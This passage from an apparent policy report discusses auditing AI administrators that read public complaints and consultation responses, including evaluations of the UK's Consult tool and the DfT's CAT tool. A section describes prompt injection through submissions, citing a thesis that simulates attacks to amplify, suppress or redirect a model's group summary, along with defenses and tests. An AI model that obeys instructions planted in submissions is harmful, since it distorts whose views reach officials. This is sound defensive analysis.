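Social scientists run similar tests, called audit experiments, on human officials. They send officials requests that are identical except for one randomly chosen feature, then compare the responses. The Chinese experiment on threats of protest was an audit experiment. Each county got only one version of the request, so officials saw no duplicate that could make them suspicious. A test of an AI administrator should count replies and also check whether the problem was fixed, such as whether the water runs clear or the payment arrives.

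An AI administrator is easier to audit than a county official in one respect, because testers can give a copy of the system the same complaint a hundred times with one word changed. But a copy doesn't include the people who visit homes and test taps, so some test complaints have to go through the live system. The independent reviewer should know which complaints are tests, so that the tests don't delay real cases or end up in the next detector's training data.

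Invented complainants also can't show what happens to people who give up halfway. To find out, researchers could ask clients of charities and advice centers for permission to follow their real complaints.

After a consultation, an outsider should be able to pick a complaint at random and trace it to a decision. Aaronson and Moreno tried something similar when they asked whether governments had shown evidence of using the comments they received on AI. In Australia, they couldn't even verify who took part in the live events, including a virtual town hall with 345 participants, because the government had released no details.

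### When a language model reads the submissions

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help officials read them. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question, such as "cost" or "safety." Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response.

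*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing themes and wrongly added ones, was 0.76 out of 1. The themes ranked in nearly the same order of popularity whether Consult or the reviewers assigned them.

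Consult did much worse with views that weren't on the list. Reviewers marked 793 responses as containing an "other" theme, while Consult used that label only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, they also removed Consult's label "no reason given." **Consult could therefore label a complaint that nobody had anticipated as having no reason.** The figure of 793 overstates the problem, because reviewers added some of the labels by mistake or to record general negativity. Reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had appeared in a longer list that Consult drew up and then condensed.

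The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger evaluation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, while two reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time. Consult was no less accurate for people who reported a disability.

The comparison between 73% and 65% makes Consult look better than it should. Every reviewer started from Consult's answer and edited it, so a reviewer's answer differs from Consult's by one set of edits but from another reviewer's by two. Officials also gave further feedback on the themes between the two stages of the evaluation.

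Blind tests, in which people analyze the responses without seeing the machine's answers, avoid this problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool's F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75 in blind tests and 0.93 when people corrected its work. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. In the blind tests, the tool also found only about 75% of the themes that people had found.

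The department therefore has people read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes. Its guidance for human analysts recommends building a list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 300 ruined shopkeepers wrote to a consultation with 100,000 responses, a sample of 200 would have only a 45% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 1,000. Small samples suit a search for the main themes, but an administrator also needs to find rare, severe harms. It could use a second model to look only for responses that describe serious harm, and have people read those.

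### Submissions written for the machine

A submission can also contain text meant to control the AI that reads it. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, the AI wrongly treats part of the submission as an instruction. A forger who can do this doesn't need to fake a crowd of protesters, because one letter might change how the AI summarizes all the others.

The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studied this danger by simulating attacks, using opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks tried to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus that a language model wrote for the group. The thesis examines how their success depends on the balance of opinion in the group and on the style of persuasion.

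The thesis also tests a defense that combines a detector for injected instructions with a structured form for recording people's opinions. The model is also trained to resist such instructions through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good answers. The thesis concludes that models are more robust when they reason. The structured form should help because an entry such as "opposes the toll, lost customers" leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But complaints that don't fit the form may be lost, so a designer who adopts this defense should repeat the test for deafness.

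Testers can give the AI reader the same letters with and without a planted instruction and check that its summary stays the same. The test set should also include innocent letters that resemble attacks, since someone who writes "please ignore my previous letter" may only be correcting a mistake. If the detector finds a real planted instruction, the system should remove the instruction and still read the complaint, because an opponent may have sent the letter to discredit the campaign.

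People should keep reading some submissions themselves. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models academic reviewers who can read a paper or leave it to an AI that authors may try to manipulate. When the chance of detection is moderate, only authors of weak papers attempt manipulation, so catching it indicates a weak paper, and reviewers read some papers themselves. A similar conclusion is harder to draw about protest, because an organizer with a true complaint may cheat as readily as one with a false complaint.

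The UK government says officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses. But in the Scottish evaluation, reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each response and hoped to eventually stop checking every one. Testers could plant a few errors among the answers and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers make fewer corrections over time, that count would show whether the tool had improved or the reviewers had stopped paying attention.

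### Warning signs in use

Organizers will change their methods after the system launches, so passing a test beforehand is not enough. The independent reviewer should watch for patterns like these:

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shifts after surges from a single organizer | The organizer has learned how to move the system | A union or charity keeps finding real problems | Whether the decision survives without that organizer's messages, and whether the harm was real |
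| Volume rises while the share of senders who confirm their messages falls | Somebody is adding fake or borrowed names | More people are afraid to answer, or contact details are out of date | A small random sample, pursued hard |
| Complaints fall while measured harm stays the same | People have given up, or the system is blocking them | People are exaggerating less or making fewer duplicate complaints | Visits to affected people who didn't complain |

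To check for the first sign, the reviewer can rerun past decisions on a copy of the system, leaving out one organizer's messages each time. If removing any one of 20 organizers changes one decision in 50, but removing a particular trade association changes 15 of the 50, the association deserves a closer look. It may have been right all 15 times, which the reviewer can check by comparing those decisions with the measured harm.

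The second sign is easy to misread. Suppose an administrator receives 10,000 messages one year and 80% of sampled senders confirm theirs, which suggests 8,000 genuine messages. The next year it receives 40,000 and only 35% confirm. The confirmation rate has fallen, but the estimate of genuine messages has risen to 14,000. If only 20% had confirmed, the estimate would still be 8,000 and the whole increase in messages would be suspect. The administrator should therefore track the estimated number of genuine messages as well as the confirmation rate.

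For the third sign, the useful figure is complaints per unit of harm, since people may have given up complaining, as they did at the benefits office that kept underpaying them. If most of the fall in complaints comes from one district, something there may be stopping people from complaining, such as a new identity check that many residents can't pass.

The designer should decide beforehand which signs will trigger an outside investigation, because an administrator that is meeting its targets has little reason to start one.

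### Should the administrator publish its rule?

In Kenya, publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard rule with a published robust one increased the error by only 9.3%. Designers can therefore cut the error added by publication by more than half if they assume from the start that forgers will read the rule.

Publishing the rule mainly helps people who don't have a consultant. When Kenyan participants couldn't see the rule, only about 39% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75% when they could. In a consultation, residents who didn't know the rule might spend a weekend collecting signatures when a photograph of their tap would have counted for more.

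A secret rule would put off casual forgers too. But a well-funded forger can send slightly different complaints and see which ones succeed, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. The administrator's most determined opponents would then understand the rule, while ordinary residents wouldn't. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the administrator has stopped taking complaints into account. European data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems.

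Publishing all the software reveals more than publishing the rule. Consult's code is open source, so a tenants' association could run a draft through its own copy to see whether the tool would label it "no reason given." A forger could test a thousand drafts the same way. The designer should therefore give attackers the code during testing and shouldn't rely on any defense that depends on keeping it secret.

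A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts as evidence, how much weight each kind gets, the sensitivity of policy and the results of both tests. The administrator can withhold details that would help forgers much more than citizens, such as exactly which patterns its detectors look for and which senders it will contact next. For example, residents need to know that a photograph of brown water is enough to bring an inspector to their street, but not which doors the inspector will knock on.
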